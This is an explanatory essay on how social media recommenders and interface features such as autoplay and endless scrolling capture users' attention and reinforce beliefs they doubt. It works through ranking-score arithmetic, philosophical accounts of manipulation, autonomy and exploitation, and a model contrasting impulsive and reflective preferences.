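# Attention capture and blocked belief revision: how recommenders and interfaces can harm their users, and the design remedies proposed

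## How recommenders, interfaces and persuasive technology work

A recommender is software that chooses which items a person sees on a website or app, and in what order, usually by predicting how that person will react to each one. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and they suggest songs on Spotify and films on Netflix. Critics often object to hateful or false items, but two other harms can occur without any such content. The first is attention capture, which roughly means holding people's attention in ways that bypass or outlast their decision to give it. The second is blocked revision, in which a system leaves people less able to change or give up a belief that they would change on evidence they accept.

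Ruth, an invented user, opens an app one evening to answer a message from her sister. She answers it in under a minute but stays for forty minutes. Nothing she watches is false or even unpleasant, but she had meant to go to bed.

Ruth also believes that gluten gives her headaches. She gave up bread two years ago and the headaches eased, but this spring they came back while she was still avoiding it, and she has begun to wonder whether gluten ever caused them. For weeks afterwards, her feed keeps showing her videos by people whose headaches vanished when they stopped eating wheat. Each video may be an honest account of one person's experience.

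The same system produces both the lost evening and the weeks of videos. Its ranking layer selects and orders the items, and its interface layer presents them and records what Ruth does.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

A platform has far more posts than it can score carefully at each visit, so it first narrows the pool. Twitter, now X, published much of its recommender's code in 2023, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the steps. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model trimmed the list, and a large neural network scored what remained. According to X (2026), the current feed still combines posts from followed accounts with posts found elsewhere, and ranks them all with a model built on the technology of Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company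 xAI. Other platforms use a similar process with different numbers. Instagram's last ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates per request, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta.

The model then estimates how likely the viewer is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. Instagram's estimates include the chances that the viewer will like, comment on, save or share a post, tap through to the author's profile or follow the author, as well as the number of seconds the viewer will spend on the post. The estimates are based on the viewer's past behaviour and that of people with similar histories. Much of what the model predicts is habit. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's prediction that a viewer would like a post and the rate at which that viewer had liked posts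 before.

The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance of one reaction, and each w is the value the platform assigns to that reaction. Suppose the platform is choosing which of two posts to put at the top of Ruth's feed: a friend's photographs of a new kitchen or a video about gluten and headaches. All the numbers in this example are invented.

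| Reaction | Weight | Chance for the photographs | Chance for the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Stay over 30 seconds | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Hide the post | −20 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The photographs score 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.64. The video scores 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.90 − 0.10 = 1.28 and goes first, although Ruth is nearly four times as likely to like the photographs. Because the formula is a sum, a high value for one reaction can make up for a low value for another. Here, the chance that she will stay contributes 0.90 of the video's 1.28.

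If the predictions stay the same but the weight on comments falls from 8 to 2 and the weight on staying falls from 2 to 0.5, the photographs score 0.37 and the video about 0.31, so the order flips. Li and Gao distinguish estimating how people will react, which is forecasting, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. In Twitter's 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The weights that X published in August 2026 lowered the reply weight to 5.0. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that such changes are common. It also notes that Twitter gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", which let users improve a feed by marking what they did not want.

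Chen and colleagues describe how Instagram sets the weights at least partly through an automatic search, which tries out settings on live traffic and tunes them against a few headline measures. People then exercise their judgment largely in choosing those measures. The paper treats sessions and daily active users as the core measures of visits and retention, and reports that the team's new scoring terms raised both on Meta's other products.

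The formulas in use are more complicated than the table shows. Instagram's also multiplies some groups of terms together. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of how recommenders affect users' sense of self, reproduces a simplified formula that subtracts points when a post is probably clickbait, low-quality news or from a fake account. A ranking score is therefore mostly a forecast of reactions, but seldom entirely. Brown also describes a moderation step before the scoring and a re-ranking step after it that can stop a single creator from filling the top of the feed.

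Finally, the platform records what happens. Suppose Ruth watches the gluten video to the end and leaves a comment saying that her own headaches came back anyway. The platform logs a completed view and a comment. Ruth's history is one of the inputs to the predictions, so her next batch of posts can change at once. The platform also periodically retrains its models on the logs of all its users. If the predictions for the next such video rise to 0.60 for staying and 0.08 for commenting, its score rises from 1.28 to 1.82. Her sceptical comment has then helped to bring her more of the content she doubts. A platform could classify comments by their content and treat hers differently, but the formula alone counts all comments the same way.

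### What the screen adds

The score determines which video comes first, but the interface determines whether the video starts by itself, whether the list has an end, and what brought Ruth to the app.

Four features matter most. A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, is usually on by default. Endless scrolling loads new items as the user nears the bottom of the page, which removes the point where they would have to decide whether to continue. Notifications reach people who are not using the app. Ruth opened the app because of a notification, which was useful because her sister really had written. Once she had replied, the app returned her to its home screen, where a video was already playing.

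In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) reviewed 27 articles on harmful interface design and argued that researchers who assess AI systems tend to overlook the interface. For example, researchers often audit a recommender by using fake accounts to simulate different habits and collecting the recommendations. This method shows what the ranking layer selects, but not how a countdown to the next video or a screen that hides the time affects a tired person late at night. The review also cites scholars who credit TikTok's popularity partly to its vertical video format, which among other things makes poor recommendations less noticeable.

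A company can change the ranking layer and the interface independently. For example, it could switch off autoplay without changing the ranking model's weights. But the two layers affect each other, because the platform also collects its data through the interface. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which each interaction supplies information that shapes later output with no further action by the developers. For example, when a video autoplays and a user is slow to stop it, the platform may log thirty seconds of viewing that the user never chose, and the ranking layer then uses those seconds as evidence about the user.

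### Where the subject comes from

In a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. A wealth of information therefore creates a poverty of attention, and somebody has to decide how to allocate what little there is. Simon was thinking of managers and government offices, and concluded that a new information system lightens the load on people only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Recommenders arguably do this by reducing millions of posts to a short list. Brown introduces them as a response to the problem that, in the legal scholar Tim Wu's account, speech is plentiful and listeners' attention is scarce. But a list that refills for as long as Ruth keeps scrolling gives out as much as she will take, so it seems to fail Simon's test.

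A second line of work began in the late 1990s with B. J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist who studied how computers can persuade people and named the field captology. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises Fogg's definition of persuasion as any attempt to shape, reinforce or change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Fogg thought computers had an advantage because they are interactive and can adapt to the user. Fogg's own definition excluded coercion and deception. Persuasive technology, meaning interactive technology designed to change what people think or do, was thus a neutral category from the start, and it includes apps that help smokers quit.

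Later critics used the same vocabulary to criticise the industry. The Center for Humane Technology's *Persuasive Technology*, a teaching guide, explains notifications with three factors that also appear in Fogg's later work. Motivation is the wish to know what friends are saying, ability is the single tap that opens the app, and the trigger is the red dot on its icon. Tristan Harris, the organisation's co-founder, contrasts a tool, which sits unused until someone picks it up, with social media, which Harris says has its own goals and uses people's psychology against them. The contrast is useful, but the goals belong to companies, and they enter the product through the measures and weights described above. The guide comes from a campaigning organisation and states some psychological claims more firmly than its arguments support, such as the claim that notifications mimic natural signs of danger.

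Fogg and the critics both consider what designers intended. Ibrahim and colleagues instead call a design feature harmful if it has harmful effects because, they argue, outsiders can rarely establish intent. This makes the subject easier to study, and it also means that a feature meant only to save people a tap can count as harmful.

### Engagement signals and considered preferences

An engagement signal is a recorded behaviour, such as watching, clicking or liking, that a recommender treats as a sign of interest. A considered preference is what a person wants on reflection, rather than what they do on impulse. Ruth's considered preference that evening was to answer her sister and go to sleep, but the recommender recorded forty minutes of engagement signals and treated them as interest.

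Brown explains why what people watch is poor evidence of what they want. Suppose someone skips one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The viewer may have enjoyed it and want more like it, or may have found it eye-catching but think such videos a waste of time. The viewer may also have watched in irritation, or looked away from the phone because a spouse had started talking. The log is the same in every case. Brown takes the general point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot infer people's preferences from their choices alone. For example, someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker feels content or ashamed. The Center for Humane Technology gives the example of drivers who slow down to look at a car crash, which doesn't mean they want more crashes.

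Some signals involve more of a decision than others. Writing a reply takes effort, but Brown argues that spending time on a post barely counts as an action. Platforms still invest in measuring time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Musk, X's owner, described work on better predicting how long users view posts and which ones they read to the end. The effect on people's feeds was still unclear. Finishing a long post is perhaps better evidence of interest than pausing at a picture, but readers can finish a post and later wish they had skipped it.

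The gap shows up in data as well as in thought experiments. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users. The researchers measured each user's personal values with a questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism, then compared the posts from accounts the user followed with those selected by X's recommender. The recommender was more likely to select posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Users may still have wanted to see some of the clashing posts, since many people want to know what their opponents are saying. But the finding is consistent with the mechanism in which people reply to posts that annoy them and the recommender counts those replies in the posts' favour.

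Engagement signals still have some value. Someone who watches gardening videos every weekend very likely enjoys them. But the signals are misleading when people act on impulses they wouldn't endorse on reflection, because the log usually records only the impulse.

Autonomy is at stake there, meaning the capacity to form and act on beliefs and aims that one can recognise as one's own. This definition draws on the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Brown quotes. They hold that manipulation damages people's capacity to make decisions they can "recognize and endorse as their own". People can be influenced and still be autonomous in this sense. Ruth's sister influences her all the time, and Brown argues that other people's advice is one of the main ways anyone learns what they want. A feed can also help people learn this. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie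 House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines.

Brown worries that users cannot see why a recommender shows them what it does, and so may draw false conclusions about themselves. They may draw false conclusions about the world for the same reason. When Ruth sees her tenth gluten video in a fortnight, she may think the evidence is mounting, even though the videos keep coming largely because she watched the earlier ones. Her lost evening is harder to judge. She abandoned an aim of her own, but people also give up an early night for a good novel, and few would say the novelist wronged them.

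## When holding attention becomes capture, and why it may wrong a person

If the app wronged Ruth by keeping her up, but a good novel that kept her up would not have, the two must differ in more than respectability.

Four questions help to identify when holding a user's attention becomes capture. Did the time she spent differ from what she had intended? Would she endorse spending it that way on reflection? How hard was it to stop? Did the design hold her attention by exploiting a weakness? Here, a weakness is a tendency that keeps people going whether or not they get anything out of it, such as the pull of unpredictable rewards or the habit of leaving default settings unchanged.

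| Case | Departs from intention? | Endorsed on reflection? | Hard to stop? | Exploits a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping novel | Often | Usually | Somewhat | A little, through suspense |
| A crying child | Yes | Yes | Very | No, since nobody designed the crying |
| A slot machine | Often | Often not | Often very | Yes |
| A useful alert | Briefly | Yes | No | No |
| A user content with hours of scrolling | No | Apparently | Unknown | Probably |

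Trying to keep people's attention can't be what distinguishes capture, because writers do it too. A writer on a panel published by American Compass, a US think tank, pointed out that writers also try to lure people on to the next sentence and page. Novels generally don't capture readers in the harmful sense, because most people who finish a thriller at two in the morning are tired but glad they did. The book is also the same for every reader, and it ends. But a reader who is sick of a series and still buys every volume to find out who survived is closer to the gambler.

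Capturing someone's attention before they have decided where to direct it isn't always bad. A crying child does this to a parent, and few parents would want it otherwise. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, the philosophers Schuster and Lazar (2024) give the example of a child struggling in shallow water. They argue that a bystander who has to make an effort to stay focused on the child responds worse than one whose attention is seized by the scene.

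The slot machine fails on every count for a gambler who brings £20 for an hour's fun and leaves at closing time having lost £300. Bhargava and Velasquez (2021), in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, cite the psychological finding that rewards of varying size or frequency sustain a behaviour better than predictable ones. They also repeat critics' comparison between pulling down a feed to refresh it and pulling the machine's lever. But the machine that captures the first gambler can merely entertain another, who loses £20, shrugs and goes home.

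It helps to judge an alert and each step after it separately. The notification about her sister's message was useful to Ruth, but what came afterwards kept her awake.

The remaining case is the contented user. Martin, also an invented example, is retired and watches short videos for three hours most evenings. He intends to and says he enjoys it. He has never tried to stop, so nobody knows whether he easily could. The same design that kept Ruth up keeps him watching.

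These cases suggest that a design captures a person's attention when it exploits a weakness to hold it in a way the person would not endorse on reflection. The usual evidence of capture is that people spend longer than they intended, since they notice this and can report it. The harder it is to stop, the more severe the capture. Ruth was captured if she would not endorse those forty minutes on reflection, while Martin, as far as anyone can tell, was not captured.

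Reflection requires more than a quick answer to a survey, though. Martin should know roughly how the feed chooses his videos, and ideally he should have spent a week without it. If he then goes back happily, that's strong evidence that the app has not captured him. The company still built an app that works by exploiting people's weaknesses, and it suits Martin partly by luck.

### Persuasion, manipulation and addiction

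Critics often call such designs manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting its weak points. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The weak points include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as following the crowd, and a particular person's fears or debts, which online services are well placed to learn about. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

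Persuading someone means offering reasons they can weigh, while coercing them means cutting down their options until only one makes sense. Unlike manipulation, both usually happen in the open. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one way of manipulating. For example, someone who wants the house cleaned might falsely tell their partner that the partner's mother is about to visit. But a manipulator can also play on guilt or frame the facts cleverly, without saying anything false.

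They apply the same definition to nudges, which are changes to the setting of a choice that steer people towards one option. A nutrition label is in plain view and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. They say that putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though it may still be justified.

Capture overlaps with manipulation but differs from it in three ways. Manipulation has to be covert, whereas autoplay could keep Ruth up until midnight even after she had read a whole book about it. Manipulation also has to be intentional, whereas an automatic search for ranking weights that bring more visits may settle on weights that capture people without anyone having planned it. And manipulation can be over in a second, as when a misleading button gets someone to share their contacts, whereas capture takes time. Capture is also distinct from persuasion, since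 each can occur without the other, as when a feed keeps Ruth up or a good lecturer changes her mind.

Some critics use "manipulation" far more loosely. The Oxford philosopher James Williams, in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), discusses an experiment in which Facebook and researchers at Cornell University reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of about 700,000 people for a week. Users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same emotional direction, and news of the experiment caused an uproar. Williams replied that media design manipulates people all the time, and that this is more or less what media do. If every medium is manipulative, though, critics need another word for the cases worth objecting to.

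Addiction is a lasting condition, whereas capture can happen in a single evening. Bhargava and Velasquez adopt six marks of addiction from the psychologist Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, changes their mood, and causes conflict, and the person needs more and more of it, feels distress without it, and relapses after trying to stop.

Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media vary too widely to be very useful. Bhargava and Velasquez cite studies that used different questionnaires and found rates of 8.6 per cent in a sample of young Peruvians and 36.9 per cent among social media users in a sample of Indian students. When they wrote, the American Psychiatric Association had not officially classed excessive internet use as an addiction. One can object to capture without settling whether such use is an addiction.

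### The argument from autonomy

The best-known complaint about capture is that it costs people some of the authorship of their own lives. Williams makes the case at length, and the argument has roughly these steps:

1. People's lives are their own only if what they do over the years roughly follows aims and values that they would stand by.
2. Platforms steer people towards other aims, such as spending more time on the platform.
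3. The steering works, because the designs favour impulses over intentions.
4. It wrongs people to steer them away from their own aims by working on their impulses.

So capture wrongs people, even when each hour they lose is worth little.

Williams compares a person's higher values to the stars a traveller steers by. Missing a deadline because of a video is annoying, but it is worse to find that one's habits have drifted away from those of the person one wanted to be.

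The second step is easy to overstate. Stanford's *Manuscript Workshop with James Williams* (2018), an event page for a discussion of his book, quotes the book's claim that digital technologies direct people towards "goals that may or may not align with our own". When the goals do align, there is much less to object to, as when a language app sends reminders to people who already want to learn.

Williams illustrates the third step with his own experience. He says social media made him unusually competitive for other people's approval, and he spent more and more time thinking up clever posts for the likes, not because they were worth saying. This effect didn't require malice. The creator of Facebook's like button wanted people to send each other "little bits of positivity", but the button soon proved useful for collecting data and keeping people engaged.

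*Stand Out of Our Light* also extends the argument to politics, on the ground that political authority rests on the will of citizens. In an interview with Nautilus, Williams said that democracy assumes people who can deliberate and understand different ideas, and compared the technologies to an attack that overwhelms a computer with requests. This is a much bigger claim than the one about individuals, and the argument about Ruth doesn't show that millions of lost evenings add up to a weaker democracy, though they might.

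The fourth step is the moral one, and a Kantian can say more about why it holds. In *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) argue that people have moral duties, to themselves and to others, to protect autonomy from problematic uses of technology. They contrast this with the many self-help books that recommend less phone use as a route to a happier life. On their account, autonomy involves, at minimum, the ability to set and pursue ends for oneself. This ability has a special moral weight, which Kant connects to what makes someone a person and not a thing to be used. They conclude that because smartphones and the businesses behind them threaten this ability, people have a duty to guard it, whether or not doing so would make them happier.

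In an earlier paper, *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (2022), Aylsworth and Castro argue that each person ought to be a "digital minimalist", someone who uses devices intentionally and in ways that don't conflict with their own ends. They argue that each person also has a matching duty to others, to be an "attention ecologist". In their book, they give particular attention to what parents owe their children.

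The Kantian version explains how a company can wrong Ruth even if she enjoys the videos. If it treats her decision to go to bed as an obstacle, it shows too little respect for her as someone who makes decisions. The argument starts from Ruth's duty to guard her autonomy, but it also applies to the company, which has much more power over the design. It would be strange if Ruth had to guard her autonomy while the company had no duty not to interfere with it.

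### How much control do platforms have?

Everything so far assumes that the designs work. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, thinks critics have assumed far too much. He reconstructs what he calls the control argument from their writings. The argument is that certain stimuli capture attention automatically and people can't prevent it, that platforms capture attention this way, and that a sustained loss of control over one's attention is harmful. White finds versions of this argument in Williams, in Aylsworth and Castro, and in Bhargava and Velasquez, among many others.

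The first objection comes from psychology. For decades researchers divided the control of attention into top-down, when people follow their own goals, and bottom-up, when something bright or loud draws them. Critics of platforms tend to describe notifications as bottom-up forces that overpower people's goals. But newer research has found that attention also depends on past rewards, moods and motives, which fit neither category. Ruth looks at her buzzing phone partly because earlier buzzes were rewarding. White also criticises Williams for treating willpower as a limited supply that technology drains, since that theory has explained and predicted self-control poorly. And if people had no control over their attention, nobody could blame a parent who stares at a phone and ignores a child.

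The second objection is about advertising, which pays for most of this. White draws on the writer Tim Hwang's 2020 argument that targeted advertisements mostly fail. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental. In a 2009 study, around 8 per cent of users accounted for 85 per cent of clicks, and most clicks came from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44 per cent of viewers clicked on them, but now fewer than 1 per cent do.

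Hwang's figures concern how well advertisements sell. They are good evidence against the claim that platforms control what people buy, but much weaker evidence that platforms can't hold people's attention. A feed can keep Ruth awake even if an advertisement in it fails to sell her a mattress. The platform can make money from her attention as long as advertisers keep paying for it, whether or not they are wasting their money. The fall in clicks on banners may mean that people have learned to ignore advertisements while staying on the page.

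The objection from psychology is more serious, because it's plainly false that nobody can resist. People close apps all the time. But the autonomy argument requires only that the design makes stopping much harder than it would otherwise be, and that the person would want to stop. The Kantian version depends on people having some control, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Someone who can plan ahead but tends to give in when their phone is within reach can have a duty to put it in another room.

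White offers a different account of how platforms can harm people. It builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number replaces a richer value. For example, someone who wants to be healthy buys a step counter and ends up caring about steps, even though a step count doesn't measure sleep or diet. Over time, value capture leads to value collapse. People attend to what they value, so those with narrow values stop noticing the experiences that might have shown them what was missing. They could still look elsewhere, but they have lost the motivation.

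To support the link between value and attention, White cites a 2011 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues. Participants learned, without realising it, to associate a colour with winning money. In later tasks, the colour slowed them down even though it was irrelevant to what they were looking for. White admits that a small cash reward is not the same as a value, and that a laboratory task is very different from using a feed. Ironically, the effect is also close to what the critics meant by capture, since participants lost time to a colour they had every reason to ignore.

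In a footnote to a draft of the paper, White adds that advertisements and recommendations may well improve by becoming better at shaping people's values and choices, rather than by literally controlling anyone. If so, Ruth should worry less about losing control of her thumb than about her desires gradually changing.

### Exploitation, and whether users consent

A different complaint is that companies gain from people's weaknesses. Bhargava and Velasquez make three related arguments, all about addiction. The first is that addiction harms people. They connect the harms to seven of the ten capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers necessary for a life with dignity, such as health, thought and relationships with others. The evidence is partly correlational, and they acknowledge that critics dispute it, but they think longitudinal and experimental studies support a causal link.

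Bhargava and Velasquez's second argument is that platforms insult users as well as harming them. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to each user, using data from that user's own behaviour, so Ruth helps to build the feed that keeps her up. They compare this with paternalism, which insults people by implying that they don't know what is good for them. They argue that a company that uses people's own behaviour to addict them implies something worse, that what is good for them doesn't matter at all.

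The third argument uses the philosopher Allen Wood's account of exploitation as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own ends. This can be fine, as when a basketball player takes advantage of an opponent's lapse in concentration, but it is wrong when it also shows disrespect. Social media companies profit from addicted users' cravings, and those users can't easily avoid temptation when they try to quit. A recovering gambler can stay out of casinos, but someone trying to give up social media still needs the internet for work, school and medical results.

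The companies can reply that social media does a lot of good. Bhargava and Velasquez agree, but argue that people could have nearly all of that good without unpredictable rewards or endless scrolling. Williams, in the chapter *The Monster and the Bank*, refuses to weigh the benefits at all, because doing so would concede that technology may work against its users in the first place. That refusal is reasonable only if people can have the benefits without the capture. This is difficult for a platform funded by advertising, because it earns more the longer people stay. By contrast, Bhargava and Velasquez explain that a cigarette maker doesn't mind if customers buy a packet and throw it away, and that a streaming service can thrive if subscribers pay but hardly watch. Companies could say that the designs pay for a free service. A gentler service might earn less or have to charge, which is a real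 cost, but that doesn't make it acceptable to raise the money by addicting people.

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) extend the complaint from addicts to the whole market in which people trade attention for services and companies sell that attention to advertisers. They use the philosopher Debra Satz's account of noxious markets, which are markets that are toxic to important human values. A market in votes, for example, would be noxious even if every buyer and seller were satisfied. Satz's four criteria are harm to individuals, harm to society, weakened agency in participants, and exploitation of their urgent needs. Doing badly enough on any one can be sufficient to make a market noxious, and Castro and Pham think the attention economy does badly on all four.

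Their best evidence of weakened agency comes from the industry. Nir Eyal's design guide *Hooked* (2014) teaches developers a four-step cycle. A trigger such as a notification brings people to the app, they do something easy in the hope of a reward, they get a reward that varies, and they add something of their own, such as a photo, which makes them more likely to return. Eyal compares the variable reward to slot machines and lotteries. Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, described the company's approach as "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology" and said that its inventors understood this and did it anyway.

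The obvious objection to both papers is that users consent. Nobody made Ruth install the app, and she keeps coming back. If adults want to trade an evening for free entertainment, it is hard to see how that wrongs anyone.

Castro and Pham reply that many people have little choice about taking part. Friends arrange weddings on Facebook, and in parts of Asia people do business through messaging apps. People also join for one purpose, such as keeping up with friends, and get a product built to keep them there as long as possible. The point about choice is weaker than it sounds, because Satz's examples of urgent need include sweatshop workers, and missing an invitation is a much smaller problem. But the point about purpose is a good one. Ruth agreed to use the app, which isn't the same as agreeing to each technique in it, especially when techniques such as autoplay are on by default.

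Castro and Pham also say that their complaint about vulnerability would no longer apply if people could see what the products were really for and could opt out of the hooks. This seems right, and it gives companies a way to earn the consent they claim to have. If a platform offered Ruth a plain choice between an endless feed and one that stops, and she chose the endless one, she would have much less to complain about.

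### Failing to notice other people

Ruth's consent also doesn't release her from what she owes other people. Suppose she spends an evening babysitting with her eyes on her phone, and the child puts herself to bed without any trouble. Schuster and Lazar argue that Ruth was still negligent, because part of her job was to listen out for the child. Likewise, a good friend notices when a friend is depressed, even if they can't do anything about it.

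Schuster and Lazar assess attention by what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons, and argue that doing this well is a moral skill. Like repairing bicycles, it has standards of success, takes practice and is shaped by the available tools. A child may stare at a person in a wheelchair, whereas most adults have learned from other people's reactions how to be considerate without staring. They worry that people who let recommenders direct their attention will get less of this practice. The recommenders may also direct them to the wrong things, or to the right things in the wrong way.

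Simone Weil, a French philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that real attention was essential to ethics and truth. In *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy*, the philosopher Kathryn Lawson argues that feeds replace this attention with a hollow substitute.

But people have always relied on others to direct their attention, and a mechanic doesn't lose her skill by using a better tool. Schuster and Lazar accept that recommenders are necessary when there is so much information, and that they could help people notice things that matter. Without a feed, Ruth might never have heard about a flood in her sister's town. Whether recommenders weaken the skill overall depends on what people would otherwise be doing, and an hour of scrolling that replaces an hour of television probably takes away little practice. The babysitting case doesn't depend on whether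 the skill weakens, because a design that holds Ruth's attention while she is babysitting takes it from a child who has a claim to it and has agreed to nothing.

### Whose standard?

The definition of capture relies on the person's own judgment, and Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2024) think that this is part of the problem. In *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending*, a manifesto that draws on Buddhist philosophy, they criticise marketers for treating attention as a commodity and liberal reformers for treating it as a resource that belongs to the individual user. Their example of the liberal approach is a 2023 resolution of the European Parliament. They argue that both groups assume the purpose of attention is to get people what they want.

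They argue instead that attention is never neutral, because it always belongs to a wider set of habits, relationships and moral ideas, which they call an ecology, and that its purpose should be to relieve suffering, one's own and other people's. They don't ask anyone to give up desire. Buddhist texts distinguish *tanha*, the reflex of chasing whatever seems pleasant, from *chanda*, the desire for a lasting happiness that goes with a thoughtful life. They think feeds train people in *tanha* and promote the ideal of "the free flow of easy gratification", in which effort and waiting have no value. On this view, Martin's contentment isn't conclusive, since that ideal may have shaped what contents him.

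This invites the charge of paternalism. A man who has worked for forty years and enjoys watching short videos in the evening may reasonably ask why a group of philosophers should decide that he is wasting his time. Bombaerts and colleagues would answer that no design is neutral, so a feed already favours some ideal of how to live, and people ought to be able to see which one. That is a fair point against companies that claim only to give people what they want, but it doesn't yet give him a reason to prefer the Buddhist ideal to his own. The manifesto mostly leaves that question to further research on how technology might help people examine their ideals.

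Williams is open to the same charge at times. He complains that technology leads people away from their values, but he also complains that it favours simple pleasures over complex ones. These are different complaints, because plenty of people value simple pleasures. White's account has a similar weakness, because it assumes that rich and complicated values are better than simple ones. It can also become impossible to refute. If Martin says he is unhappy, that counts as evidence of harm, and if he says he is happy, a critic can say his values have collapsed.

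A complaint about capture can avoid most of this by relying on the person's own standard. Ruth wanted to go to sleep, so she can object to the lost time without anyone else ranking novels above videos for her. The remedy can also leave people's choices intact. Castro and Pham propose warnings like those on cigarette packs because they want a response that treats users as agents.

Martin's case is still hard because a feed may have changed what he wants over the years. The week without it, and some knowledge of how it works, would give him a chance to find out whether it has. If he still prefers his videos after that, his friends can tell him what they think he is missing, and he can weigh their reasons.

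## How training on engagement works against what people want on reflection

Even a company that didn't rely on advertising and cared only about Ruth's welfare could have kept her up just as late, if it judged her welfare by how much she watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this mistake can arise whatever a company's incentives. Their mathematical model describes a platform whose owners want only to make users happy but can observe only what those users do.

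They compare the owners to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl across the room. The host could refill a bowl of salad without a second thought, but a host who only counts how much people eat will treat the crisps and the salad alike.

### Two selves and two feeds

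In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a series of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also gives something up with every item, because the user could have spent that time on something else.

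Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's real preferences are those of the reflective self. Someone who regrets always having been sensible might dispute this, but the assumption fits the idea of a considered preference.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the platform could give Ruth either of two feeds, and that after each item she continues with a fixed probability c. She then sees 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) items on average.

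| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of each item to the reflective self | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of each item in time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of continuing after each item | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected items | 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Net value | 2.5 × (1 − 0.4) = +1.5 | 10 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −2 |

A system that maximises the number of items watched picks feed B, because Ruth watches four times as much of it. On reflection she would reject feed B, since it leaves her worse off than not watching at all. Even if her time had no other use, feed A would be worth 2.5 to her and feed B only 2.

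If Ruth knew all this, she would never open the app just for feed B, but she might open it to read a message from her sister. Suppose the message is worth 1 to her, and she expects to see one video on her way out. She then expects a net gain of 0.8, but on average she ends up with a net loss of 1.

Users in the full model are harder to fool, because the reflective self can predict what a visit will be worth on average, including the part it won't control. The visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested, and each item brings an average value v and costs W in time. After each item there is a probability q that this interest lasts. Once it has gone, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item, which happens with probability p each time. The user gets nothing from these later items but still pays for them in time. This gives two formulas:

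expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't visit. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, meaning how strongly it tempts people to have one more.

Suppose that v is 1, W is 0.4 and q is 0.6, and that a company gradually makes its content more moreish without making it better.

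| Moreishness (p) | Expected items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.8, a visit would run to 6.5 items and leave the user 0.1 worse off, so the user gives up the app. The company sees sessions grow longer with every change until the user suddenly deletes the account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the setting that leaves the user with no net benefit. They think this helps explain why people who publicly quit a platform are often among its heaviest users.

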